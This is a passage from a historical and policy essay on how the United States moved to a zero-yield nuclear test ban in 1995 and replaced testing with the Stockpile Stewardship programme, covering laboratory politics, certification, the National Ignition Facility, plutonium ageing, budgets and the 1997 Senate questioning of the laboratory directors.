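Congress added a legal commitment that autumn, when the defence authorisation act for the 1994 fiscal year ordered a stewardship programme to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law listed weapons design among these competencies, although the government had no plans for new designs. The act did not settle how many people or machines the laboratories needed.

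### A review that did not ask about cost

In 1994 the Energy Department asked JASON, the panel of independent scientists, to review the programme. The panel strongly endorsed it and supported most of the new facilities. *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (Mello, 1995), a critique written for a citizens' group near Livermore, argued that the department had practically guaranteed this result by its choice of questions. The department had asked whether the programme would contribute to science, the laboratories' skills and confidence in the weapons, but not which projects were necessary, which mattered most or whether any was worth its price.

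Greg Mello also seized on the word "compensation", the JASON study's term for the programme's basic principle. The scientists meant that better instruments and computers would make up for the information lost when testing stopped, but Mello played on the word's other meaning, payment. He pointed out that the scientists also worried that countries without nuclear weapons might conclude that the United States was giving up tests only to get better at designing bombs without them. Those countries had some grounds for suspicion, since the Pentagon had told the Energy Department in 1994 to maintain its ability to design and certify new warheads.

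Mello thought a small technical staff could keep the existing weapons safe and reliable by inspecting them and rebuilding them when necessary, much as Kidder had proposed. His criticism of the review seems fair, because a panel that does not compare costs cannot say whether a $4 billion programme is better than a $1 billion one. But he did not show that the cheaper plan would work, and the government had little reason to take the risk when it needed the laboratory directors' support for a treaty.

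### The threat to Livermore

With the Cold War over, many people in Washington doubted that the country still needed two laboratories to design nuclear weapons. O'Leary asked a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, to consider the future of her department's laboratories. Its 23 members worked for ten months and delivered their report on 1 February 1995, according to *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (AIP's FYI, 1995).

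The Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists* reported that the task force wanted to move Livermore's weapons design work and stockpile responsibilities to Los Alamos over five years. Livermore looked after only four of the eleven weapon designs then in the stockpile. Livermore's defenders argued that Los Alamos needed a rival to check its work, but the task force thought the government could get a second opinion in other ways. Under its plan, Livermore would keep enough weapons expertise to provide one for a few years and would continue working to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

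More radically, Galvin's panel also urged the government to hand its large laboratories, possibly including the three that worked on weapons, to an independent non-profit corporation, Physics Today reported. The panel found the Energy Department's interference in the laboratories' work excessive.

Yet the task force supported the National Ignition Facility, with some reservations, and recognised that building it at Livermore would strengthen the weapons work there. Von Hippel later called the laser facility a lifeline for a laboratory that some in the administration considered redundant. In 1995 Livermore therefore risked losing its whole role in weapons, not just its tests, and Stockpile Stewardship gave it a justification for keeping that role.

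### How large a test to allow

A complete ban was still not certain. In the spring of 1993 most of the national security agencies had agreed to propose a treaty that would permit explosions of up to one kiloton. The proposal was abandoned after someone leaked it to the *Washington Post* and the senators who had pushed for an end to testing sent the president a stiff letter.

When treaty talks opened in Geneva in 1994, American negotiators asked to ban everything except hydronuclear experiments with yields of up to four pounds of TNT equivalent. Von Hippel felt partly responsible because he had suggested such experiments in the meetings with O'Leary as a substitute for some of the proposed tests. He came to regret the suggestion because the exception invited other countries to ask for larger exceptions. France wanted a higher limit, and Russia wanted to keep tests with yields of tens of tons.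 Chinese and Russian officials told him informally that their weapons designers would find zero easier to accept than four pounds. They may have believed, wrongly in his view, that American scientists could learn much more from such small explosions than their own could.

Countries without nuclear weapons were also pressing for a full ban. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. They agreed to complete a test ban no later than 1996, so the administration now had to settle its position.

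That spring the Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, hosted a classified meeting at its headquarters in Omaha. The three laboratory directors explained to O'Leary, Reis and senior officers what they could learn from tests at different yields. Hecker recalled that at one kiloton they thought they could do most of what the stockpile needed, using results from past tests to estimate how a weapon would perform at full yield. They would learn less at 500 tons and still less at 100. At a yield of four pounds they could still answer some important safety questions, as Los Alamos had done during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Livermore's leaders considered these four-pound experiments less important than Los Alamos's leaders did.

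By Hecker's account, most participants favoured a yield limit of a few hundred tons, but O'Leary disagreed. Such a limit would have given the laboratories noticeably more confidence in their old bombs without letting them design new ones.

The Pentagon took up a version of the idea. Bell explained its reasoning in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies accepted that the country would not need tests once Stockpile Stewardship was fully working, in about ten years, but the Pentagon worried about the years before that. If a fault in an indispensable weapon forced engineers to rework the whole design, they would want to test the new version at least until the boost gas ignited, which takes a yield of about 500 tons. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow a test in that situation, but it did not propose any routine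 tests.

### The JASON panel's answer

On 3 August 1995 a JASON panel led by Drell reported on the value of small nuclear tests. The panel concluded that the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. It drew on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. Like Kidder in 1987, the panel attributed the faults that had once needed nuclear tests mainly to incomplete or inadequate design work. It also thought that all the remaining types had adequate performance margins and that engineers could widen these by simple means, such as adding boost gas or refilling it more often.

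The panel ranked these improvements and the stewardship programme above tests with yields of 500 tons, which would have had to continue indefinitely. It saw no need for hydronuclear experiments. It found a permanent test ban acceptable as long as the United States could withdraw if a serious fault appeared.

Drell had supported the 15 tests two years earlier, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an opponent of all testing. Mello objected instead that Drell worked at a Stanford physics laboratory that received about $180 million a year from the Energy Department. That funding might have made him more favourable to the department's research programme, but it is a weaker explanation for the findings on small tests, which veteran bomb designers also signed.

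The panel did share one of the laboratories' worries, warning that managers would have to motivate people to do work that had "lost some of its glamor and excitement" without new designs and tests.

The panel's report also exposed a weakness in the Pentagon's proposal to allow tests of up to 500 tons. The panel thought designers might need a test of more than 10 kilotons for the most serious faults, far above that limit. The allowance would probably also have prevented a treaty, since the Geneva talks needed the agreement of every country. A right to withdraw would allow a test of any size, but it had a political disadvantage, because a president would have to leave the treaty publicly before a test could go ahead.

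### General Shalikashvili's question

General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still had to decide what to recommend. That summer Reis and Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, took the three laboratory directors to see him at the Pentagon. Hecker remembered Shalikashvili asking whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable.

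Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but that he also could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. The group then discussed what it would take to maintain them, and the directors described the stewardship programme.

Hecker thinks Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had told him they could not do their job without it. It would have been hard for a general to claim more confidence in the weapons than the people who had to vouch for them. Hecker may overstate his own importance, as Harold Agnew probably did when he took credit for changing Carter's mind. But the chiefs had wanted the 15 tests in 1993, so they would have been receptive to a firm demand from the directors.

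Hecker's technical position was fairly close to Agnew's, since neither could vouch for the weapons indefinitely without tests. Agnew had presented this uncertainty as a reason to reject a lasting ban, while Hecker presented it as a risk the president could choose to take. Hecker thought a laboratory director should give technical advice and leave the politics to others. In the summer of 1995 he told Congress that testing was the easiest and best way to keep the weapons safe and reliable, but that politicians had to decide what the country would lose by testing.

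He had also given up on a return to regular testing, which he thought no government would allow unless the world became much more dangerous. The most he could hope for was an occasional test. Ideally he would have had both that and a strong research programme, but if he had to choose, he preferred the research programme because it would attract clever people who could solve unforeseen problems. He feared that a laboratory with only an occasional test to carry out would decline into a routine repair shop.

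### The announcement of 11 August

In the first week of August, as Hecker remembered it, Curtis and Reis called to tell him that Clinton had chosen zero yield and to ask whether he would support the decision. Hecker had been a director for almost ten years, while Bruce Tarter had run Livermore for only about a year and Narath's laboratory had less at stake. Hecker promised that Los Alamos would do everything it could to show that the country could maintain its weapons without tests. But he asked Curtis and Reis not to present him as an advocate of the treaty, which he considered a handicap in his job.

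Bell said Clinton made the decision on the evening of 10 August. Either Hecker's date is wrong by a few days, or officials secured his support before the president made his final decision.

Hecker also thought that "zero" made little sense to a physicist. Plutonium gives off neutrons even when it sits on a shelf, and Livermore's planned laser was meant to produce small fusion reactions. Everyone understood that the rule forbade hydronuclear experiments and anything larger, but to his knowledge nobody had written a full list of what it allowed.

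France announced on 10 August that it too would accept a complete ban, although it still planned a last series of tests in the Pacific. Clinton announced the American decision the next day in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (Clinton, 1995). He said that O'Leary and the laboratory directors had assured him that "we can meet the challenge of maintaining our nuclear deterrent" without testing. That assurance sounds more confident than what Hecker had told Shalikashvili, but Clinton added that he could not dismiss the possibility, however unlikely, that the stewardship programme would fall short.

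Reporters asked whether the president had overruled the Pentagon. Bell said that the relevant agencies had unanimously recommended the decision. As a White House spokesman he had reason to stress their agreement, but the Pentagon did get something in place of a 500-ton allowance. The president publicly promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty if an essential weapon needed a test.

### Six safeguards and a yearly report

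That promise was the last of six safeguards that Clinton attached to the treaty. The International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, from an office of the State Department, gives the full text. In short, the United States would:

1. run a Stockpile Stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments;
2. maintain modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. keep the basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind it;
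4. improve its methods of monitoring the treaty;
5. continue to develop its intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons;
6. be prepared to withdraw and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type that they considered critical.

The first safeguard replaced Kennedy's promise of vigorous underground testing with a promise of vigorous research. The second repeated the Joint Chiefs' 1963 demand almost word for word.

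Senator Joe Biden later called the safeguards critical to the administration's decision to seek zero yield, according to the Congressional Research Service. He also pointed out that, as statements of policy, they could not bind later presidents. Clinton said that the stewardship programme would need support from both parties in Congress for a decade and beyond. The laboratories were therefore accepting a permanent ban in return for funding that Congress would have to approve every year.

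Hecker valued the promise of strong laboratories most. He expected the withdrawal clause to be extremely difficult to use and understood the announcement as the end of testing. He therefore worried about what would happen if a director lost confidence in a weapon in five or ten years, a concern he had raised with Shalikashvili and many others. The director would have to go to the president, uninvited, and say that the country must either test the weapon or retire it. Hecker doubted that a director could easily get such an unwelcome message across.

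The answer was annual certification, in which the government would ask the laboratory directors every year whether each type of weapon was still safe and reliable. Previously, a director had certified a weapon only once, when it entered the stockpile. Hecker believed that the change was General Shalikashvili's idea, meant to make it easier for the directors to speak up. It was a sensible reform, since people find it easier to answer a routine question than to raise an alarm. It also made the treaty's future in the United States depend each year on the assessments of three directors whose laboratories relied on the stewardship budget.

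### All three laboratories survive

Reis quickly used the announcement to tell Congress and the White House budget office, in effect, that if the government wanted both a test ban and reliable weapons, it would have to pay for them. Hecker spent many days with him making the case.

On 25 September Clinton rejected moving weapons work out of Livermore. In his *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, Clinton (1995) recalled that the directors' assurances had allowed him to choose a zero-yield ban. He said he had concluded that "the continued vitality of all three" weapons laboratories would be essential to confidence in the stockpile.

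O'Leary gave a more specific reason at a press conference that day. The Defense Department, which she called her major customer, "was not comfortable" without an independent check on Los Alamos, and Livermore would provide it. *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (AIP's FYI, 1995) adds that a University of California advisory panel had recommended keeping all three laboratories for about ten years, because the science of maintaining weapons without tests was still immature. The university ran Livermore and Los Alamos, so it had an interest in the outcome.

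The argument still has some force. While the laboratories were testing, a design team could learn from an explosion that it was wrong. Without tests, the main check on its work is a second group of experts who know enough to disagree. The test ban had given the government its best reason to keep Livermore working on weapons, although Livermore's leaders had resisted a ban for almost 40 years.

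## What Stockpile Stewardship does and what it has cost

By the autumn of 1995 the three laboratories had a research plan and the president's promise to support it. They now had to show that they could assess a nuclear weapon without exploding one.

A single nuclear test could show designers how the whole weapon performed, from the high explosive to the secondary. Under Stockpile Stewardship, scientists study the stages of the explosion in separate experiments. They then use computers to calculate how the complete weapon would perform, but no experiment checks that calculation.

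### Replacing a test piece by piece

Los Alamos studies the implosion of the pit at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT). Engineers build a full-size mock primary with real high explosive and a substitute for the plutonium. Two electron accelerators, set at right angles, produce short bursts of X-rays to take pictures of the pit as it collapses. Designers try to predict the pictures, so a mismatch can reveal a mistake in the computer code or in their own judgment. Reis and colleagues write that these instruments let designers analyse implosions far more precisely than they could in the years of testing.

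Because a substitute metal may not behave exactly like plutonium, scientists in Nevada use explosives to compress small amounts of real plutonium in subcritical experiments. The work also lets crews practise many of the skills they would need for a nuclear test.

DARHT's full-size tests therefore use no plutonium, and the Nevada experiments use less than the full amount. Reis and his co-authors conceded in 2016 that they still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive crushes it as it would in a real pit. To help fill this gap, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress set up within the Energy Department in 2000 to run the weapons programme, is building an accelerator called Scorpius. It will take X-ray images of subcritical plutonium experiments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*.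 The project is late. In JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the government's independent scientific advisers urged NNSA to start experiments at the new Nevada facility before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

Scientists use Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) to study the thermonuclear part of the explosion. Its 192 laser beams enter a hollow gold cylinder and heat the inner wall, which gives off X-rays. These heat a peppercorn-sized capsule holding frozen deuterium and tritium. The capsule's surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest inwards until the fuel is hot and dense enough to fuse. In a weapon, X-rays from the primary compress the secondary in a broadly similar way, so scientists can use the laser to study some of the same physics on a tiny scale. The Z machine at Sandia and the Omega laser at the University of Rochester are used for related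 work.

The computer codes combine these results. They contain models of how metals flow, how radiation moves and how nuclei react, and scientists adjust some of the inputs until a code reproduces selected results from old nuclear tests. Every assessment still draws on those tests, which ended in 1992. The codes are most trustworthy for weapons similar to those tested, and less so as a weapon ages or engineers change it. A code can also match an old test only because two errors cancel out.

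In 1993 the planners thought they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, and a million times faster than the machines designers routinely used for nuclear calculations. Computing speed was doubling about every 18 months, which would have produced only a hundredfold rise in that time. The laboratories worked with manufacturers on machines that split a calculation among thousands of processors, and they met the goal of 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations a second. By 2016 they had reached about 200 times that speed. This is the programme's clearest technical success, although the accuracy of the results still depends on the physics in the code.

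### Margin over uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have expressed much of their confidence in a weapon as the ratio of a margin to an uncertainty. The National Academies explained the method in 2009 with the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts. Engineers test many detonators and find that the required voltage varies by up to 5 volts. They design a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts (150 − 100) and the total uncertainty is 15 volts (10 + 5), so the ratio is 50/15, or about 3.3. Even in the worst case, the system supplies 140 volts to a detonator that needs 105.

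A weapon has to pass many thresholds in sequence, and the laboratories try to estimate a margin and an uncertainty for each one. One important threshold is the energy the primary must release to ignite the secondary. The 1995 JASON panel defined the margin for this threshold using the lowest primary yield designers expected. With the newer method, the laboratories calculate the margin from the designers' best estimate of the yield and report the uncertainty separately.

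Here is an example with invented numbers. A secondary needs 100 units of energy from its primary, and designers expect the primary to deliver 120, so the margin is 20. If the uncertainty is 8, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5. Over 40 years the plutonium ages and the expected output falls to 112, which cuts the margin to 12. If the uncertainty is still 8, the ratio falls to 1.5. The weapon should still work, but if it kept losing margin at the same rate, the ratio would reach 1 after another 20 years, and designers could no longer rule out a failure.

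| Age in years (invented) | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

The laboratories could respond to this decline in two ways. Engineers could raise the margin, for instance by adding boost gas. If that added 8 units to the margin at year 40, the ratio would return to 2.5. Alternatively, scientists could reduce the uncertainty by learning more about ageing. If better experiments cut it from 8 to 6, the ratio at year 40 would be 2, and it would not fall to 1 until year 70. This would extend the weapon's useful life by ten years without modifying it.

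The ratio can also fall without any change in the pit. If scientists found that they had been overconfident and raised the uncertainty to 12, the ratio at year 40 would drop to 1. The ratio therefore depends on the experts' knowledge and on how honestly they estimate their uncertainty.

The National Academies judged the method sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not yet identified all the thresholds and margins. They also warned that it relies on expert judgment, and therefore on keeping good weapons designers. Adding up the uncertainties works for a detonator but may not work for a whole weapon, where barely passing one threshold can make the next harder to pass. In the method's early years, a senior Sandia manager told the National Academies that putting numbers on uncertainty was still only a goal. JASON was still warning in 2026 that some statistical analyses of old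 data are difficult and risky.

A more basic weakness is that nobody can calculate a margin for a failure nobody has thought of. In the early 1980s, a Los Alamos nuclear test of the W80 warhead in the cold revealed a problem that earlier experiments at the same temperature had missed. Before that test, the warhead's designers could have reported a comfortable ratio of margin to uncertainty. When JASON reviewed the method in 2005, it noted that the halt in testing ruled out direct experimental checks of a weapon's performance.

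### The yearly letter

The defence act for fiscal year 2003 turned General Shalikashvili's idea of asking the laboratory directors about the weapons every year into a legal requirement, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

Each letter takes most of a year or longer to prepare. At Los Alamos, more than 1,000 people contribute to an assessment of about 100 pages over nearly 14 months, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*. Staff review what inspections, experiments and calculations have taught them about each weapon type the laboratory is responsible for.

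The law requires each laboratory to have a "red team" of other experts who challenge the assessment's findings and report to the director. In a message published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of its directors described a red team of specialists from all three laboratories and a separate assessment by Livermore. This kind of independent check helped save Livermore's weapons work in 1995.

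Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, explained in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* that the director sends a signed letter each September to the heads of the Energy and Defense Departments and the chair of their joint Nuclear Weapons Council (Mason, 2021). Sandia's director writes about the non-nuclear parts, and the commander of Strategic Command also sends an assessment.

The reports are due by 1 December. The law, as published on the government site govinfo, requires each to state whether one or more underground nuclear tests are necessary to resolve a problem. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a plain-language summary of the current law, says the directors and the commander must also name any test that might be useful and explain why. By 1 February the two secretaries add their comments and send everything to the president, who passes it on to Congress.

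Reis and colleagues report that the two secretaries certified the stockpile after every yearly assessment in the programme's first two decades. That is reassuring, but outsiders cannot easily check the assessments because the details are secret. The red teams provide a real check on one laboratory's mistakes, but they are less likely to correct a belief that all three laboratories share, and their members depend on the same budget as the people they review.

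### The laser that missed its deadline

NIF has had the most trouble of the programme's big machines. Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* (2000) gives the originally advertised price as $1.2 billion. Livermore finished the laser in 2009 for $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion more than the estimate when construction began in 1997, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). The final price was about two-thirds above the 1997 estimate and nearly three times the advertised price. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the Energy Department.

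The construction cost did not include the campaign to achieve ignition, which the laboratories defined as getting at least as much energy from fusion as the laser delivered. The budget for this campaign rose from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), and NNSA moved the campaign's completion date back a year to September 2012. JASON had warned in 2005 that an earlier target of 2010 was unlikely to be met. Livermore then took four years to act on JASON's recommendation to set up a standing committee of outside experts, and had it report to Livermore's director instead of NNSA.

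Livermore also missed the 2012 deadline, as Pleasanton Weekly's *The lab's giant laser misses key deadline* (2013) reported. The best computer codes available when NIF was planned had suggested that ignition was feasible on a laboratory scale. But the capsules were far more sensitive to small flaws than designers had expected. Slightly uneven heating spoiled the implosion, as did the plastic membrane, only 110 nanometres thick, that held the capsule in place.

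Livermore finally achieved ignition in December 2022, with a fusion yield of 3.15 megajoules (Gizmodo, *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough*). The yield reached 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. On 7 April 2025, a shot produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

That record equals the energy of about two kilograms (four and a half pounds) of TNT, slightly more than the four-pound limit that American negotiators had once wanted for hydronuclear experiments and that Clinton gave up in 1995. The zero-yield rule still permits such experiments because the capsule contains nothing that can sustain a fission chain reaction. A one-kiloton nuclear test would release nearly 500,000 times as much energy.

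Livermore has begun to use ignition for weapons work. In October 2025 its scientists exposed grams of plutonium from an old pit and a new one to an intense burst of neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot. They wanted to know how the material would withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, such as one from an enemy interceptor. The results will help certify the W87-1, a warhead now in development. Before 1992 the Defense Department would have answered this kind of question with an underground weapons-effects test.

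Debris has since damaged the laser's glass optics, and managers cut its maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while crews repaired the worst beamlines. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), blamed delays in maintenance funding. In April, NNSA (2026) approved the next stage of an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton expects the upgraded laser to operate from 2032 and to produce yields above 30 megajoules. The laboratory's plans also include preparing for a later facility with yields above 200 megajoules.

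NNSA and laboratory officials told GAO in 2010 that missing the ignition deadline would not immediately affect the stockpile, but that the consequences would grow as weapons aged. They seem to have been right about the immediate effect, because the annual assessments had continued for a quarter of a century before NIF achieved ignition. NIF had contributed other data since 2009, but the country evidently did not need ignition to keep certifying its existing weapons. Whether it will need ignition for older or more heavily altered weapons is an open question.

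### How long plutonium lasts

Research on plutonium has probably done more to settle the argument about ageing weapons. When the programme began, people had been making plutonium metal for barely 50 years, and nobody knew how it would behave after 60 or 80. Each plutonium atom that decays knocks neighbouring atoms out of place and leaves behind a helium atom. Many experts feared that the helium would collect in growing holes and make the metal swell and weaken fairly suddenly.

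Scientists examined old pits from the stockpile. To look further ahead, they also mixed ordinary weapons plutonium with plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so the mixture accumulated decades' worth of damage in a few years. They found helium bubbles but no sudden swelling. The bubbles seemed to stop growing once the pressure inside them balanced the strength of the surrounding metal, and many of the displaced atoms moved back into place.

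In October 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits in the majority of weapon types would last at least 85 years. In its review that year, JASON put the minimum lifetime for most types of primary above 100 years, according to SRS Watch, a group that campaigns against pit production in South Carolina. The average pit is now about 43 years old.

These lifetimes are estimates of when a weapon will have lost too much margin, and they vary by weapon type. A design with a large margin can tolerate more change in its plutonium, which is why the 1995 JASON panel gave such priority to widening margins.

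JASON reported in March 2026 that tests before 2010 had shown no decline in the plutonium properties that matter for weapons, but that scientists had since begun to see some effects of age. Five years into a ten-year research plan that NNSA started in 2021, JASON concluded that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not call present performance into question. Its public summary gives no new estimate of the plutonium's lifetime. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030.

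NNSA at first tried to keep this unclassified summary from the public, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). The group thinks the findings undercut NNSA's claim that it urgently needs to make new pits, although JASON also advised establishing the capability to do so in case problems appear. The important finding for the 1980s dispute is that plutonium did not suddenly fail with age.

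### What it costs

The planners' early-1990s estimate of $4 billion to $5 billion a year is roughly $9 billion to $11 billion in 2026 dollars. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work, two and a half to three times the original plan after inflation. The comparison is rough because the planners may not have counted everything the weapons budget covers today, such as guards, transport and computer security.

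Less than half of the money goes to research. The table shows recent budgets in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The "Extra" column shows separate funding that Congress provided in a 2025 tax and spending law. NNSA planned to commit most of that funding in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Extra | 2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research, technology and engineering | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
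| Modernizing production | 5.4 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Maintaining and modernizing warheads | 5.2 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Security, transport and other | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| **Total** | **19.3** | **20.4** | **3.9** | **27.4** |

Research takes about a sixth of the $27.4 billion requested for 2027, or $4.6 billion, and production modernization takes about a third. The research line covers the laser, the supercomputers and most of the science that replaced testing. The laboratories also receive money outside that line for work on new versions of warheads and, at Los Alamos, for making pits. The $4.6 billion is a better starting estimate than the total of what the country pays to do without tests, though it also includes work on new weapons.

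NNSA describes the 2027 request as a 35 per cent increase, but the increase is only about 13 per cent if the extra money is counted as part of 2026. Congress may not grant the full request. By July the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would provide 17 per cent less than NNSA requested for all its programmes combined, including naval reactors and work against nuclear proliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

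### Is the programme larger than maintenance requires?

Kidder and Mello had argued for a small staff that would inspect weapons and rebuild them to the original design. By that standard, much of Stockpile Stewardship is unnecessary, and critics suspect that its real purpose is to preserve the laboratories' ability to design new weapons. Nuclear Watch New Mexico campaigns against weapons work at Los Alamos. Its press release *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* complains that spending on the laboratory's weapons programmes will rise by $1 billion, to $6 billion, in fiscal year 2027, and calls the official reasons "empty excuses for new-design nuclear weapons".

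The critics are right that the programme preserves design skills. Congress ordered it to do so in 1993, and its architects say they wanted the new machines to demonstrate the laboratories' competence to other countries. The laboratories have also used these skills. In the mid-2000s Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a "reliable replacement warhead", which they hoped to certify without a test. The National Academies thought this possible in principle if the design stayed close enough to ones that had worked in tests. Congress declined to pay for further development. The 2027 research request includes a new programme to design and prototype weapons quickly, which seems to go beyond maintenance.

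The programme's defenders reply that design and maintenance need the same people. Factories can't copy old weapons perfectly, and each refurbishment moves a warhead a little further from the version that designers tested. Someone has to judge whether a new adhesive or a slightly different casting matters, and an inspector with a checklist may not be able to. The W68 and W84 support this argument, because their yields fell short for reasons nobody could trace.

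The reply justifies keeping some designers and good experimental tools, but it doesn't show how many people the country needs or whether it needs every machine. The critics' best evidence is the ignition campaign, since the yearly certifications went on for so long without ignition. Defenders can make their strongest case with the plutonium research, which has given the country a reason to keep old pits in service. A staff that only inspected and rebuilt weapons would have struggled to produce that research.

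### Can calculation replace a test?

Other critics think the programme promises too much. In October 1999 former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and former CIA director John Deutch wrote to the Senate that nobody had made the scientific case for maintaining the stockpile over the long term without tests. They thought the programme was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing.

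Reis and colleagues concede that such doubts were arguably justified at the time, but they point to the record since then, citing a congressional advisory panel that concluded in 2014 that the programme had "succeeded in sustaining confidence" in the weapons. This is only a partial answer, because confidence can persist even when it is mistaken. Fetter had warned in 1992 that scientists might become overconfident without tests.

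NIF's history gives the sceptics a better argument. Some of the country's best weapons scientists used their best codes to predict ignition, and they were wrong for ten years. They found out because they could fire the laser and measure the result. They would have no equivalent experiment to reveal a similar mistake about a complete warhead.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the weapons codes. When NIF opened, nobody had ignited a capsule with a laser, so its designers were predicting something new. American warheads come from designs that have worked in nuclear tests, so the codes only have to estimate the effects of modest changes. Even the original testing programme left large gaps, since the laboratories usually fired fewer than ten shots of each design. Calculation backed by experiments is therefore a reasonable way to maintain an old weapon with a healthy margin, but a much less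 convincing way to approve a new design that differs greatly from the tested ones.

The sceptics' concern about experience has become harder to answer. Hecker had wanted experienced designers to try the new tools before they retired. The computers arrived soon enough for that, but ignition came 30 years after the last American test. Scorpius was still unfinished in 2026, when a designer who was 35 at the time of that test turned 69.

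## 1996 to 1999: the laboratory directors and the Senate's rejection of the treaty

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. He needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attended, so even with all 45 Democrats he would need 22 Republicans. The treaty could not enter into force for any country without the United States, as Spring (1999) noted in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, a paper urging the Senate to reject it.

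The three laboratory directors had to vouch for the weapons every year, and their advice on whether the weapons would keep working was what counted for undecided senators. Hecker said in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that plenty of people could tell a president about the benefits of a test ban, but only the three directors could warn him that the country would lose confidence in its weapons without tests.

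The directors also had to explain themselves, because their predecessors had told Congress for decades that testing was essential. Hecker heard that people in many places were saying he had sold out. A senior nuclear scientist told Government Executive in 1998 that some military officers "believed the labs had been bought off".

### Senator Kyl's twenty-one questions

Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, was one of the treaty's strongest opponents. In September 1997 he sent 21 questions to Hecker at Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter at Livermore. Hecker respected Kyl but found the questions loaded, and he suspected that Kyl was looking for a sentence to quote as proof that the directors opposed the treaty. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) reprints both directors' answers.

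| Kyl's question | Hecker | Tarter |
|---|---|---|
| Will confidence fall without tests? | It has fallen somewhat, but manageably | He is still confident, but would not be without either stewardship or extensive testing |
| Does any weapon need a test now? | No | No |
| How small a test would be useful? | 1 kiloton would help substantially; 10 would usually be enough | 500 tons for reliability; a few pounds for safety |
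| Would he certify a new design without a test? | Not a modern, lightweight one; possibly a very robust one | Probably not an entirely new one; possibly a modified version of a tested one |
| What worries him most? | Whether the government will stay committed to the programme | Late or unreliable funding |

Kyl also asked why the laboratories had changed their long-held view that testing was essential. Both directors replied that they had not really changed it. Hecker wrote that testing was still the most effective method "from a purely technical standpoint", but that once the president had decided against it, the laboratory's duty was to do the best it could without it. Tarter said Livermore's job had changed from developing new weapons to looking after old ones.

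Hecker also described the state of his laboratory in August 1995. Its budgets had dropped steeply over six years, people were trying to leave the weapons programme, and the hope of an occasional test was keeping staff from adopting a new approach. Two years later, he wrote, "the spirit and the excitement" had returned. He was unusually frank about what the laboratory had gained, and he was writing to a senator who was looking for reasons to distrust the arrangement.

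The answers also contained material that treaty opponents could use. Hecker wrote that since 1992 the laboratories had found several problems that they would once have resolved with a test in the kiloton range. Tarter said that Livermore would have tested the W87 missile warhead after strengthening its structure, if testing had still been allowed. Both men relied instead on calculations, non-nuclear experiments and a review by the other laboratory, and were satisfied with the results.

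Tarter pointed out that the United States had kept its confidence in its largest weapons without testing above 150 kilotons since the mid-1970s. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the 150-kiloton limit still let designers test a primary at full yield, which the new treaty prohibited.

In the sentence people remembered from his covering letter, Hecker wrote that the laboratories had known they "could not guarantee the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile indefinitely without testing". In the same letter, he said he still had high confidence in the weapons.

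### Is "no guarantee" good enough?

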